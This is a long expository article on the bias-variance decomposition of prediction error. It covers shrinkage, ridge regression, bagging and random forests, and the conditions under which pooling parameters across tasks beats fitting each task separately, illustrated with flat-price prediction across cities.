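# The bias-variance decomposition of prediction error and the case for shared representations

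## How does prediction error split into bias, variance and noise?

When a rule learned from data predicts a number, the bias-variance decomposition splits its average squared error into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the gap between the true value and the rule's average prediction over the datasets it could have learned from. Variance measures how much the predictions from different datasets scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that the inputs don't determine, so no rule can remove it.

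Statisticians use the decomposition to explain why a flexible model, which could come very close to the truth, often predicts worse than a cruder one. In machine learning, it is also an argument for sharing parameters. If several prediction problems, or several parts of one neural network, use the same parameters, each parameter is estimated from more data and the variance falls, but the bias rises wherever the problems differ. The strength of this argument depends on how much variance each parameter adds without sharing.

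An estate agent wants to predict the sale price of flats in Lyon from a training set of n past sales. Each sale pairs an outcome y, the price, with an input x, which lists d features of the flat, such as its floor area, its age and the distance to the nearest station. A linear model multiplies each feature by a number, called a parameter or coefficient, and adds up the results. An estimator is a rule that turns a training set into fitted parameters, or into the predictor that they define. The least squares estimator, for instance, picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors on the training set. A task is one prediction problem with its own data and its own true function from inputs to outcomes. Predicting prices in Lyon is one task, and predicting them in Marseille is another, with the same features and probably somewhat different coefficients.

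The agent cares about flats that have yet to sell, so tests on new cases matter more than the fit to old ones. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, define the expected test error as the average squared gap between outcome and prediction over everything that is random, including both the new flat and the training set. It therefore measures how well an estimator, here least squares, does on average across possible training sets of n sales. A particular fitted formula may do better or worse than that average.

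### Deriving the split

Any outcome can take the form

y = f(x) + ε

where f(x) is the average outcome among all cases with input x, and ε is whatever remains. This much assumes nothing, as Tibshirani and Wasserman point out, because defining ε as y − f(x) makes its average zero automatically. They do make an assumption in the next step, where they take ε to be independent of x, so that the noise has the same variance σ² at every input. Without it the derivation still works at each input separately, with a noise variance that changes from one input to the next. In the example of the flats, ε holds everything about a sale that the d features miss, such as the view or a buyer in a hurry. A new feature can therefore turn some of the noise into something predictable.

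The best possible predictor is f itself, and its only error is the noise. An estimator has n examples to go on and returns some other function f̂, a different one for each training set. Write f̄(x) for the average of f̂(x) over training sets. Adding and subtracting f̄(x) splits the error on a new example into three pieces:

y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f̂(x)]

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and twice the product of each pair. On average the products all vanish, for different reasons:

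- The noise ε times the gap f(x) − f̄(x). At a given x the gap is a fixed number and ε averages to zero, so their product does too. This uses only the definition of f.
- The noise ε times the deviation f̄(x) − f̂(x). Here both factors vary, and the step needs a real assumption: the new example must be independent of the training set. Then the average of the product equals the product of the averages, which is zero.
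- The gap f(x) − f̄(x) times the deviation f̄(x) − f̂(x). The deviation is a quantity minus its own average, so it averages to zero whatever the data look like.

With E[·] for the average over training sets and new outcomes, what remains is

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²]

The right-hand side is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Squared bias and variance together make up the excess risk, which is the expected test error minus the noise. Averaging over the inputs that occur in practice gives the same identity for the estimator as a whole. The identity is exact for squared error, but the losses common in classification and language modelling need their own versions.

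Suppose the true value at some input is 10, the noise variance is 1, and an estimator returns 11, 12 or 13 with equal probability, depending on the training set. Its average prediction is 12, so the bias is 2 and the squared bias is 4. The variance is the average of 1, 0 and 1, or 0.67. The squared bias and variance add up to an excess risk of 4.67, which matches the average of the squared errors 1, 4 and 9. Adding the noise variance gives an expected test error of 5.67.

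The independence assumption fails on the training set because the fitted values depend on the noise in the training outcomes. Tibshirani and Wasserman show that, with the inputs held fixed, the expected test error exceeds the expected training error by (2/n) times the sum, over the training examples, of the covariance between each outcome and its fitted value. The more closely an estimator follows its training data, the more its training error tends to understate its test error.

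*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) describes two extreme estimators. The first is a curve that passes through every data point. At those points it has no bias, because the noise averages out over training sets, but its variance equals the full variance of the noise. The second is a function chosen without looking at the data. It has zero variance and, barring a lucky guess, a large bias. The nearest-neighbour estimator, which predicts the average outcome of the m training examples closest to x, falls between these extremes. For fixed inputs its variance is σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of the noise, according to Tibshirani and Wasserman. Going from one neighbour to ten cuts the variance tenfold but usually increases the bias, because the added neighbours are further away and may have different true values.

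### What the average runs over

f̄ is the average of the models fitted to infinitely many hypothetical training sets. In the simplest reading, each set contains n new examples from the same source. Some analyses keep the n inputs fixed and redraw only the noise in the outcomes, which statisticians call a fixed design. Others redraw the inputs as well, which is called a random design. The choice changes the size of the variance.

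Neural network training starts from random parameters, called weights, and adjusts them in many small steps, now mostly using small batches of examples in a random order. The same training set can therefore yield different predictors. In experiments by Geman and colleagues, a network's output depended on its starting weights and on when training stopped, unlike the output of a nearest-neighbour rule. Data order played no part there because their networks used the whole training set at every step. For networks, f̄ averages over the training sample, the initialisation and the data order. The derivation is unchanged because the noise in a new example is independent of all three.

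The variance of a network therefore has two components. The first is the variance between training samples, after averaging over random starts and data orders. The second is the variance that random starts and data orders produce on a single training sample. The statistical argument for pooling data concerns the first component. An experimenter who retrains a network many times on one dataset, with a fresh random start each time, measures only the second and can badly underestimate the total.

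### What a fitted coefficient costs

For least squares the variance has an exact formula, and nearly all of the argument for sharing grows out of it. Suppose that the true function is linear, f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, and that the design is fixed and orthonormal. This means that across the n training inputs the products of any two different features sum to zero, while the squares of each feature sum to n. Least squares can then estimate each coefficient without regard to the others:

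β̂ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ = βⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼεᵢ

The error in β̂ⱼ is a weighted sum of the noise terms. It averages to zero, so the estimator has no bias. Its variance is σ²/n² times the sum of the squared feature values, and since that sum is n, the variance is σ²/n. For a new input whose features are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, the expected squared error of the prediction equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. There are d of them, so

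V = dσ²/n

This is the whole excess risk, since there is no bias. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same V to work out when different parts of a neural network should share parameters. In that version, each prediction may have several components, and d becomes the total number of coefficients. The noise need not follow a bell curve, as long as the noise terms are independent, average zero and have the same variance.

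Excess risk is higher when the inputs are random. A random sample covers some directions thinly and others more than their share. Variance is inversely proportional to coverage, so thin coverage adds more variance than thick coverage removes. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a short proof for Gaussian inputs. Put the training inputs in a matrix X with n rows and d columns. For given inputs, the coefficient errors have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. If the inputs have covariance Σ, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). The average squared prediction error at a new input weights the covariance of the coefficient errors by Σ, which cancels the Σ⁻¹, so the d directions contribute equally. The excess risk is therefore σ²d/(n − d − 1), provided that n is greater than d + 1.

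No estimator can avoid this if it has to work whatever the true coefficients are. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that for any distribution of inputs, least squares gives the best guarantee on expected error that holds for all true coefficients, and that this guarantee is never below σ²d/(n − d + 1). The Gaussian formula is only slightly above this bound, so Gaussian inputs are close to the easiest case. Some inputs are far worse. If a feature is zero in a good share of all cases, there is some chance that it is zero in all n training examples, which then hold no information about its coefficient, so no estimator can guarantee a finite expected error. This exception matters more for the proof than in practice, but it shows that the formula depends on the training inputs varying in every direction that will matter later.

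For large d and n the difference of one in the denominator disappears, and the variance for Gaussian inputs is close to σ²d/(n − d). With 100 training examples and σ² = 1 the formulas give:

| Coefficients d | Fixed orthonormal design, dσ²/n | Random inputs, σ²d/(n − d) | Gaussian inputs, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

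The two kinds of design differ by a quarter at 20 coefficients and by a factor of ten at 90. At 90, the prediction error is also many times the noise, even though the model is correct and the estimator is unbiased.

In the fixed design, each fitted coefficient adds σ²/n to the variance, whatever its true value. A feature unrelated to the outcome, with a true coefficient of zero, therefore adds as much variance as the most informative one. With random inputs, the increase also grows with the number of coefficients already in the model. At n = 100, the first coefficient adds about 0.010, the twenty-first about 0.016 and the ninetieth about 0.9.

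Tibshirani and Wasserman extend the count of coefficients to estimators that have none by using degrees of freedom, defined as the sum of the covariances between outcomes and fitted values, divided by σ². Least squares has d degrees of freedom, one per coefficient. Predicting the overall average has one, and averaging the m nearest neighbours has n/m. The average gap between test and training error is then 2σ²/n per degree of freedom. For least squares with 20 coefficients, 100 fixed inputs and a noise variance of 1, the training error averages 0.80 and the test error 1.20.

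Fitting each of M tasks from its own data alone requires estimating Md coefficients. Every task has the full variance V = dσ²/n, even if all the tasks have the same true coefficients and their estimates differ only because of noise.

### Measuring bias and variance by retraining

Bias and variance rarely have a formula for predictors more complicated than least squares, and an experimenter cannot tell from one training set how the predictor would have changed with another. The experimenter can instead draw, say, 100 training sets from the same source, train on each, and average the 100 predictions at every input. The squared gap between that average and the true f(x) estimates the squared bias, and the mean squared deviation of the predictions from their average estimates the variance. With R training sets the average is itself slightly off, so on average 1/R of the variance is counted as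 squared bias, which hardly matters at R = 100. A bigger limitation is that the method requires knowing f, which usually restricts it to artificial data.

Geman and colleagues did this for nearest-neighbour estimators and small neural networks. Their inputs were points in a rectangle, and the outcome was 0.9 for points above a sine curve and −0.9 for points below it. In a second, ambiguous version, they moved each point at random by up to one unit before deciding its class, so points near the curve could end up in either class. Each of the 100 training sets had 50 examples of each class. The networks had one hidden layer (a row of units between input and output) with 1 to 15 units.

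On the ambiguous version, networks with five hidden units had a variance of roughly 0.13 and a squared bias of about 0.05. Variance made up nearly three quarters of their excess risk, even though each network had only 21 weights and was trained on 100 examples. Averaged over the 100 training sets, the predictions followed the true function well except at the edges of the rectangle and the peaks and valleys of the curve, but two individual networks could look quite different. The best network size depended on the noise. In the clean version, where the curve alone decided the class, 15 hidden units did best because there was little noise for a flexible network to fit. In the ambiguous version a single hidden unit did best, although its output can barely curve and has an obvious bias. Nearest neighbours showed the same pattern, with two or three neighbours best in the clean version and eight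 or nine in the ambiguous one.

They then turned to real data, using 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, stored as images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. To make the problem harder, they flipped each pixel with probability 0.2. They kept 600 digits for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the other 600, usually 100 sets for the nearest-neighbour estimators and 50 for the networks, which took longer to train. Nobody knows f for handwritten digits, so they used the correct label in its place, and any real ambiguity in an image counts as bias. The measured variance is also too low, because two training sets of 200 from the same pool of 600 share about 67 examples on average and so resemble each other more than fresh samples would.

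The pattern still held with four hidden units, as longer training steadily lowered the bias and raised the variance. The total error was lowest after about 100 steps and then rose, even though the fit to the training data kept improving. Larger networks, each stopped when its total error was lowest, mostly had less bias and more variance. Variance dipped in the largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. Geman and colleagues attributed this to early stopping and incomplete convergence, but variance also falls with size in some very large modern networks, where that explanation may not be enough. No network got the squared error much below 2, which on the study's scale means that about 40 per cent of the digits were misclassified.

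In their last experiment, Geman and colleagues changed the representation of the inputs but kept the same estimator, a nearest-neighbour rule. The rule needs a distance between images, and the usual one counts the pixels that differ, so a digit can be far from a copy of itself shifted by one column. They replaced it with a distance that measures how much one image has to deform to match the other. Shifting a digit adds nothing to this distance, and slightly changing the angle of a stroke adds little. On the digits without flipped pixels, the rule with the old distance had performed almost identically to the best neural network. With the new distance, it did significantly better than both.

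Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) concluded that the fundamental challenges were "about representation rather than learning per se". An estimator with no built-in preferences has little bias but needs impractically many examples to bring its variance down. Building in a preference for certain functions reduces variance without more examples, and the resulting bias is harmless if those functions include a good approximation to the true one. The main difficulty is then choosing a good preference. They therefore predicted that learning to recognise objects in real scenes from examples would never be feasible, and that the ability to categorise would have to be largely hard-wired.

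The forecast was wrong, as networks trained on millions of images now recognise objects in ordinary photographs and learn most of their features from data. The statistical point behind the forecast holds up better, since an estimator built on a good representation has less to fit and so has less variance. Geman and colleagues expected such representations to come from careful design, perhaps informed by the study of living brains. A model can also learn such representations from the data of other tasks, using many training sets together to estimate the coefficients that each task would otherwise have to estimate alone.

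## Why can reducing variance improve predictions even when it adds bias?

When the true function is linear, least squares has no bias, so its excess risk is all variance. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, no unbiased estimator that is linear in the outcomes has a smaller variance than least squares. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) therefore raises the question of how any linear method could do better. It can do so by giving up unbiasedness, and a single number is enough to show why this can reduce the error.

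### Shrinking one estimate

Suppose an estimator returns θ̂ for a quantity whose true value is θ, such as the effect of a lift on the price of a flat. It has no bias and its variance is v, so its expected squared error is v. Now multiply every estimate by a fixed number c between 0 and 1. The average estimate becomes cθ, which misses the truth by (1 − c)θ, and the variance becomes c²v. The expected squared error is then

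(1 − c)²θ² + c²v

With θ = 1 and v = 1, the original error is 1. Halving the estimate gives a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so the error falls to 0.5. With θ = 3 and the same v, halving gives a squared bias of 2.25 and a variance of 0.25, so the error rises to 2.5. In general, halving reduces the variance by 3v/4 and adds a squared bias of θ²/4, so it lowers the error when θ² is less than 3v.

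The best factor follows from setting the derivative with respect to c to zero:

c = θ²/(θ² + v)

At this c the error is θ²v/(θ² + v), which is always below v. Some shrinkage helps even at θ = 3, where c = 0.9 gives an error of 0.9. Shrinking the unbiased estimate slightly adds very little squared bias. For example, shrinking it by 1 per cent lowers the variance by about 2 per cent of v and adds a squared bias of only 0.01 per cent of θ².

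Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, does the same calculation for any target T, not only zero, moving the estimate part of the way towards T. With the best shrinkage factor, the expected squared error falls by v²/(v + (θ − T)²). If v = 1, this removes the whole error when T equals θ, half of it when T is one unit away, and a tenth when T is three units away. Shrinkage helps because the estimate depends less on the data, but with a poor target the benefit is negligible or comes with a lot of bias.

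The difficulty is that the best c depends on θ, which nobody knows. An obvious remedy is to put the estimate in its place and use c = θ̂²/(θ̂² + v). Hawkins and Han (1989), in *A Minimum Average Risk Approach to Shrinkage Estimators of the Normal Mean*, trace this rule to a 1968 proposal by Thompson. For an estimate with bell-curve errors and v = 1, the expected squared errors are:

| True θ | No shrinkage | Halving | Best c for that θ | c computed from the estimate |
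|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 1.24 |

Thompson's rule provides part of the gain from shrinkage when θ is near zero, but does worse than no shrinkage when θ is 2 or 3. It is much safer than halving if θ is large, because it then shrinks very little. Hawkins and Han describe several rules of this type, each of which has a lower error than the plain estimate only if the true value lies within some distance of the target. For a single quantity with bell-curve errors, no rule has a lower error than the plain estimate at every θ, although James and Stein found one that lowers the total error for three or more quantities.

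### Ridge regression

Ridge regression applies shrinkage to all the coefficients of a linear model. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, add a positive number λ to each diagonal entry of XᵀX before solving for the coefficients:

β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

In the fixed orthonormal design, XᵀX is n times the identity matrix, so ridge regression multiplies every least squares coefficient by c = n/(n + λ). Setting λ = 0 gives least squares, and as λ grows without limit, all coefficients go to zero and only bias remains. The excess risk follows the one-number formula, with the sum of the squared true coefficients in place of θ² and V = dσ²/n in place of v. With 20 coefficients, 100 examples and σ² = 1, V is 0.20, which is the excess risk of least squares. If the squared true coefficients sum to 1, the best λ is 20 and lowers the excess risk to 0.167. If they sum to 0.1, the best λ is 200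 and lowers it to 0.067.

With correlated features, ridge regression shrinks some combinations of coefficients more than others. If the squares of the training inputs along a direction in feature space sum to e, least squares estimates the coefficient for that direction with variance σ²/e, and ridge regression multiplies that estimate by e/(e + λ). With λ = 1, ridge regression keeps 99 per cent of the estimate when e = 100 but only half when e = 1, so it shrinks the estimates with the most variance most strongly.

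Hoerl and Kennard proved that for any true coefficients there is some λ above zero at which the expected squared error of the estimated coefficients is lower than for least squares. As with one number, the variance is already falling at λ = 0, while the squared bias has a slope of zero. This is compatible with Mourtada's proof that least squares has the best guarantee over all possible coefficients, because the λ that beats least squares depends on the coefficients and no single λ beats it for all of them. The best λ for a direction is σ²/α², where α is the true coefficient along it. Hoerl and Kennard concluded that no fully automatic choice was possible and relied on the analyst to know roughly what size of coefficient made sense.

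### Averaging predictors

Averaging can reduce variance without any of this bias. Take M predictors that have the same bias and the same variance v at some input. Their average has that bias too. Its variance depends on how far the predictors err together. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum consists of M variances of v and M(M − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing by M² gives

ρv + (1 − ρ)v/M

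If ten predictors each have variance v = 1 and every pair has correlation ρ = 0.3, their average has variance 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37. If they were independent, it would be 0.1. Averaging a hundred of the correlated predictors gives a variance of 0.307, and no number of them brings it below 0.3.

The floor exists because correlated predictors share part of their error. With a positive ρ, each predictor's deviation from its own mean behaves like the sum of a common part with variance ρv and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)v. Averaging largely cancels the separate parts, but the common part is the same in every predictor, so it remains in full. In the example, averaging ten predictors reduces variance only as much as averaging 2.7 independent ones would, and even an unlimited number would match only 3.3.

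Predictors usually have a common part because they learned from the same data. One freak sale in the Lyon training set pulls all of them the same way. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, a method that runs into this limit. Ideally the agent would collect many training sets and average the predictors fitted to them, which would leave f̄ and remove the entire variance. The agent has only one training set, so bagging imitates the others by drawing n examples from it with replacement, fitting a predictor, repeating this many times and averaging. Breiman tried this on regression trees, which sort cases into groups using yes-or-no splits on the features and predict the average outcome in each group. On five datasets, averaging 25 trees reduced the squared error on test cases by between 21 and 46 per cent. For house prices in Boston it fell from 20.0 to 11.6.

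Bagging helps trees because changing a few examples can alter their splits and predictions. It does nothing for a sample mean, as a calculation in the textbook chapter *Random Forests* shows. The means of two resampled datasets have a correlation of about 0.5, and each has nearly twice the variance of the original mean because resampling adds its own variation. Averaging many of these means therefore only brings the variance back to about that of the original mean. Bagging can even make predictions worse. Breiman simulated regressions with 60 examples and 30 candidate variables, adding variables one at a time. Beyond a certain number of variables, the averaged predictor did worse than the single one, since a regression on nearly all the variables is already stable.

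Random forests reduce ρ, the correlation between trees, by letting each split choose only from a random subset of the features. The chapter tests this on 500 simulated training sets of 100 examples with 50 features. Smaller subsets lowered the correlation between trees and the variance of the forest but raised its squared bias, so choosing the subset size involves the same trade-off. Ridge regression did better than the forests on these data because the true function was linear in all 50 features.

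Adding more trees does not reduce the remaining variance, which comes from covariance between trees. In *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, O'Connell (2026) derives an exact variance formula for a forest of any size with the inputs held fixed. He attributes the covariance to trees reusing the same observations and tending to divide up the cases in similar ways.

The correlation in these formulas is measured across redraws of the training set. Once the training set is fixed, two trees in a forest are independent because each is grown with separate random draws. A large forest therefore averages away the variance from its own random draws but keeps all the variance from the training sample. The same holds for averaging neural networks trained on one dataset with different random starts and data orders.

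### The exact condition and its limits

Noise adds the same amount to the expected test error of every estimator. Replacing one estimator with another therefore lowers that error if and only if the drop in variance exceeds the rise in squared bias. This holds for any two estimators under squared error, linear or not. Lowering variance always helps if bias stays the same, but if bias rises, both changes must be compared to tell whether the error falls.

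Both sides of the condition are averages over training sets, but the agent in Lyon has only one. If θ = 1 and v = 1 again, and the errors follow a bell curve, halving the estimate halves the expected squared error. Yet the halved estimate is closer to the truth in only 53 per cent of training sets. Halving makes the estimate worse whenever the original lies between 0 and 1.33. Most of the gain comes from training sets in which the original estimate is far off. Cross-validation, the usual check on real data, does not solve this problem. It fits a model on part of the data, tests it on the rest and repeats this with the parts exchanged. *Cross-validation* (2021) proves that, for linear models, the result estimates the average error over many training sets, not the error of the particular model the analyst has fitted.

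The condition also concerns test error and does not directly depend on the gap between training and test error, which people often read as a sign of too much variance. In one comparison in *Random Forests*, a forest classified all its training cases correctly and got 23.8 per cent of the test cases wrong. A rule based on the three nearest neighbours got 13.0 per cent of training cases and 24.2 per cent of test cases wrong. The forest's gap was more than twice as large, but its test error was slightly lower. A predictor that always returns zero has no gap on average, however large its test error.

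The benefit also depends on the test data resembling the training data. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated features with mean zero, and their mean squares in the training data are 1 and 0.1. The least squares variances of their coefficients might then be 1 and 10. If the true coefficients are 1 and 6, halving both estimates lowers the excess risk on similar data from 2 to 1.65. But if the second feature varies as much as the first in new data, halving raises the excess risk from 11 to 12. Even fresh inputs from the same source shift the balance somewhat. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) proves that the bias of ridge regression is at least as large on freshly drawn inputs as on the training inputs. The variance can be smaller on fresh inputs, increasingly so as the penalty gets stronger.

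Finally, a predictor that ignores the data can have the lower expected squared error and still be useless. Rasmusen considers an estimator that always returns 17. Its expected squared error is lower than v whenever the true value θ lies within √v of 17, which may well be the case if the data are noisy enough, but the estimator contains no information about θ. Likewise, a network that gave the same price for every flat could not tell a cheap flat from an expensive one.

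## When is one shared set of parameters better than a separate set for each task?

Shrinkage helps most when the target is close to the truth, and zero is a poor guess for what an extra square metre adds to the price of a flat. For an agent who sells flats in ten cities, the average of the coefficients fitted in all ten is a better target for Lyon. Separate fitting leaves each city's estimates unchanged, partial pooling moves them part of the way to the average, and full pooling moves them all the way, so every city gets the same formula. Wang and colleagues derive the exact expected error of all three methods for linear models with equal amounts of data. Their tasks are places in a neural network that could use the same component, but the algebra also applies to cities.

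### The condition for full pooling

Take M tasks with n examples each. In every task the inputs form a fixed orthonormal design, and the noise has variance σ² and is independent across examples and tasks. Write θₜ for the list of the d true coefficients of task t, θ̄ for the average of these lists over the M tasks, and ‖·‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a list. The differences between the tasks then come down to one number,

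B = (1/M) Σₜ ‖θₜ − θ̄‖²

which is the average squared distance between a task's true coefficients and their mean.

Least squares on task t alone returns θₜ + eₜ. The estimation error eₜ averages to zero and has an expected sum of squares of V = dσ²/n, so V is the excess risk of separate fitting. Full pooling uses the average of the M estimates. Least squares would return the same coefficients if it fitted one formula to all Mn examples at once, because every task has the same orthonormal design. The pooled estimate equals θ̄ + ē, where ē is the average of the M estimation errors. Its error for task t is

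(θ̄ − θₜ) + ē

The gap θ̄ − θₜ is the sharing bias. It is the same for every training set, while ē averages to zero, so the product of the two vanishes on average. Since ē is the mean of M independent errors, its expected sum of squares is V/M. Averaged over the tasks, full pooling has an excess risk of

B + V/M

It therefore beats separate fitting if and only if

B < V(1 − 1/M)

The right-hand side is the variance that pooling removes, and Wang and colleagues call it C.

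The condition is easier to read in terms of pairs of tasks. Let Δ² be the average of ‖θₛ − θₜ‖² over all pairs of different tasks. Then B = (1 − 1/M)Δ²/2, the factor (1 − 1/M) cancels, and pooling wins exactly when

Δ² < 2V

The difference between two separately fitted estimates has variance 2V, so full pooling is better when the typical true difference between two tasks, Δ, is smaller than the noise in their estimated difference, √(2V). The gain from pooling M tasks is (1 − 1/M)(V − Δ²/2). Adding more tasks of the same kind can therefore nearly double the gain that two tasks would give, but it cannot turn a loss into a gain.

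### Pooling part of the way

Partial pooling gives task t the estimate

(1 − λ) × (its own estimate) + λ × (the average of all M estimates)

with a weight λ between 0 and 1. The error is now λ(θ̄ − θₜ) + (1 − λ)eₜ + λē. Its squared bias, averaged over tasks, is λ²B. Its variance is (1 − λ)²V + (2λ − λ²)V/M, which simplifies to V − C(2λ − λ²). Adding the two gives the risk curve of Wang and colleagues:

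R(λ) = V − 2Cλ + (B + C)λ²

At λ = 0 the curve equals V, and at λ = 1 it equals B + V/M. The best weight is

λ* = C/(B + C)

and the excess risk at that weight is V − C²/(B + C), or equivalently V/M + BC/(B + C). The term V/M is the variance of the average estimate, which partial pooling leaves alone. The term BC/(B + C) has the same form as the error θ²v/(θ² + v) for shrinking a single number. Here the shrinkage applies to each task's deviation from the average, whose true square averages B and whose noise variance is C.

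In the same notation, the excess risk is V/M + C for separate fitting and V/M + B for full pooling. Since BC/(B + C) is smaller than both B and C, the best partial pooling beats both methods, unless the tasks are identical and full pooling is already the best choice. The extra gain is limited because BC/(B + C) is at least half the smaller of B and C. Partial pooling therefore helps most when B and C are about equal. When one is many times the other, the better of separate fitting and full pooling does almost as well.

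Another way to compromise is to limit how far each task's parameters can be from a common set, instead of using a fixed weight. Agorio, Cerviño and colleagues (2025) do this in *Cross-Learning from Scarce Data via Multi-Task Constrained Optimization*, where ε is the maximum distance. Setting ε to zero gives full pooling, and a large ε gives separate fitting. For estimating several averages with normally distributed noise, they prove that some ε in between has a lower expected error than both. They extend the method to neural networks by limiting the distance between the networks' outputs, since two networks with similar parameters can still give very different predictions. In their tests, which included fitting an infection model to COVID-19 data from several countries, the compromise did better than both separate models and one model for all the data.

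### Ten cities

Suppose the agent has M = 10 cities, d = 20 features, a noise variance of 1 and a B of 0.05. A B of 0.05 spread over 20 coefficients means that a typical coefficient varies across cities with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 sales per city, the standard error of that coefficient when estimated from one city's data is 0.1. Separate fitting has an excess risk of 0.20, while full pooling has an excess risk of 0.07, of which 0.05 is bias and 0.02 is variance. Since C is 0.18, the best weight is 0.18/0.23 = 0.78, and partial pooling with that weight reduces the excess risk to about 0.059.

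| Sales per city | Separate fitting | Full pooling | Best weight λ* | Best partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.88 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.78 | 0.059 |
| 360 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.26 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0502 | 0.03 | 0.0019 |

Separate fitting and full pooling have equal error at n = dσ²(1 − 1/M)/B, which is 360 sales per city. At that point partial pooling cuts the error of either by almost half. With 1,000 sales per city, separate fitting has well under half the error of full pooling, because the variance of an estimate falls in proportion to 1/n while the sharing bias does not depend on n. A fully pooled formula keeps an excess risk of at least 0.05 however many sales it learns from. The case for full pooling is therefore strongest when each task has little data, and how much data counts as little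 depends on the number of coefficients. If the agent adds 20 more features whose coefficients are the same in every city, B stays at 0.05 and the crossover doubles to 720.

When n is close to d, pooling helps more with random inputs than in the fixed design. If each city has 25 sales and all the cities have identical coefficients, the excess risk in the fixed design is 0.80 for separate fitting and 0.08 for full pooling. With Gaussian inputs, the excess risk is exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1), which is 5.0 for separate fitting and 0.087 for one fit to all 250 sales. With fewer than 20 sales per city, least squares on one city has no unique solution, but the pooled fit still has one.

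The exact condition also assumes that the features vary equally in every task. Sui, Xu and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Learning with Covariate-Overlap Regularization*, study tasks whose inputs differ. Suppose that a flat's floor number, after scaling, has a mean square of 1 in Lyon but 0.01 in a town of low buildings. A penalty on the difference between the two floor coefficients could use the average of these numbers, 0.505, as its strength. This would strongly pull together Lyon's well-measured coefficient and the town's poorly measured one, although the town's sales contain almost no evidence that they should agree. Sui and colleagues instead calculate how much the predictions in the two places would change if both coefficients were replaced by the single value that changes them least. They set the penalty according to the size of that change, which gives a strength of only about 0.02.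 The weaker penalty adds less bias when the coefficients differ, but leaves more variance when they are the same. On data about gene activity in tissues of the central nervous system, their method had the lowest average prediction error of those they compared.

### One parameter set per group

The choice between one formula and ten leaves out everything in between, such as one formula for the coast and another for inland cities. Suppose the agent divides the M tasks into K groups and pools fully within each group. A group of g tasks has an estimation variance of V/g, and all g tasks incur it, so each group adds a total of V, whatever its size. Wang and colleagues show that the average excess risk is

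(1/M)(W + KV)

where W adds up, over all tasks, the squared distance between a task's true coefficients and the mean of its group. Merging two groups with g and h members, whose mean coefficients are a squared distance D² apart, raises W by D²gh/(g + h) and saves one V. It lowers the error exactly when

D²gh/(g + h) < V

This is a clustering problem. K-means also groups points to minimise W, but the analyst has to fix the number of groups beforehand. Here each group adds V to the total error, so minimising that total also determines the best number of groups. Since V falls as data accumulate, separate parameter sets add less error, and the best grouping becomes finer or stays the same.

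For two single tasks, the rule reduces to D² < 2V, as in the comparison of pairs. A single city should join a large group if D² is below roughly V. Two groups of 50 cities should merge only if D² is below V/25, because each group already has enough data to estimate its own coefficients well. A new city with little data can therefore gain the most from joining others.

The arrangement of the differences among cities also matters, and B does not measure it. Suppose that five of the ten cities have one set of coefficients and the other five another, with B still at 0.05. With 100 sales per city, fitting one formula to each group gives an excess risk of 2 × 0.20/10 = 0.04, compared with 0.07 for full pooling and 0.059 for the best common weight. The two formulas beat full pooling when there are more than 40 sales per city, whereas separate fitting does so only above 360.

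These figures assume that the agent knows the groups before seeing the sales. Noise makes some cities look alike, so an agent who forms groups from the fitted coefficients will find some that do not exist, and the exact formula no longer applies. Wang and colleagues show that the estimate of D²gh/(g + h) exceeds the true value by V on average. Subtracting V corrects this for one pair of groups chosen in advance. A search through many possible merges needs a further correction or fresh data.

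### Estimating the best weight

The best weight depends on B, which is unknown. Estimating B from the spread of the fitted coefficients around their own mean gives B + C on average, because noise adds to the spread. In the ten cities with 100 sales each, the fitted formulas differ by 0.23 on average and the true ones by 0.05. An agent who compared the fitted formulas directly would conclude that the cities differ more than four times as much as they do.

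Since C is known whenever the noise variance is, Wang and colleagues subtract it from the spread to get an unbiased estimate of B. This suggests a weight of C divided by the observed spread, capped at 1. The risk curve R(λ) does not cover this rule, because the weight depends on the same noise as the estimates. With two tasks, one coefficient each and a noise variance of 1 per estimate, Wang and colleagues show that the rule does worse than separate fitting if the true values are about 8.5 apart. But if the noise is normally distributed with known variance and d(M − 1) is at least 4, the rule has a lower expected error than separate fitting for every possible set of true coefficients. Another option is to choose the weight using data held out from fitting. For losses between 0 and 1, with 11 candidate weights and 10,000 validation examples, the chosen weight's expected loss is within 0.035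 of the best candidate's with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

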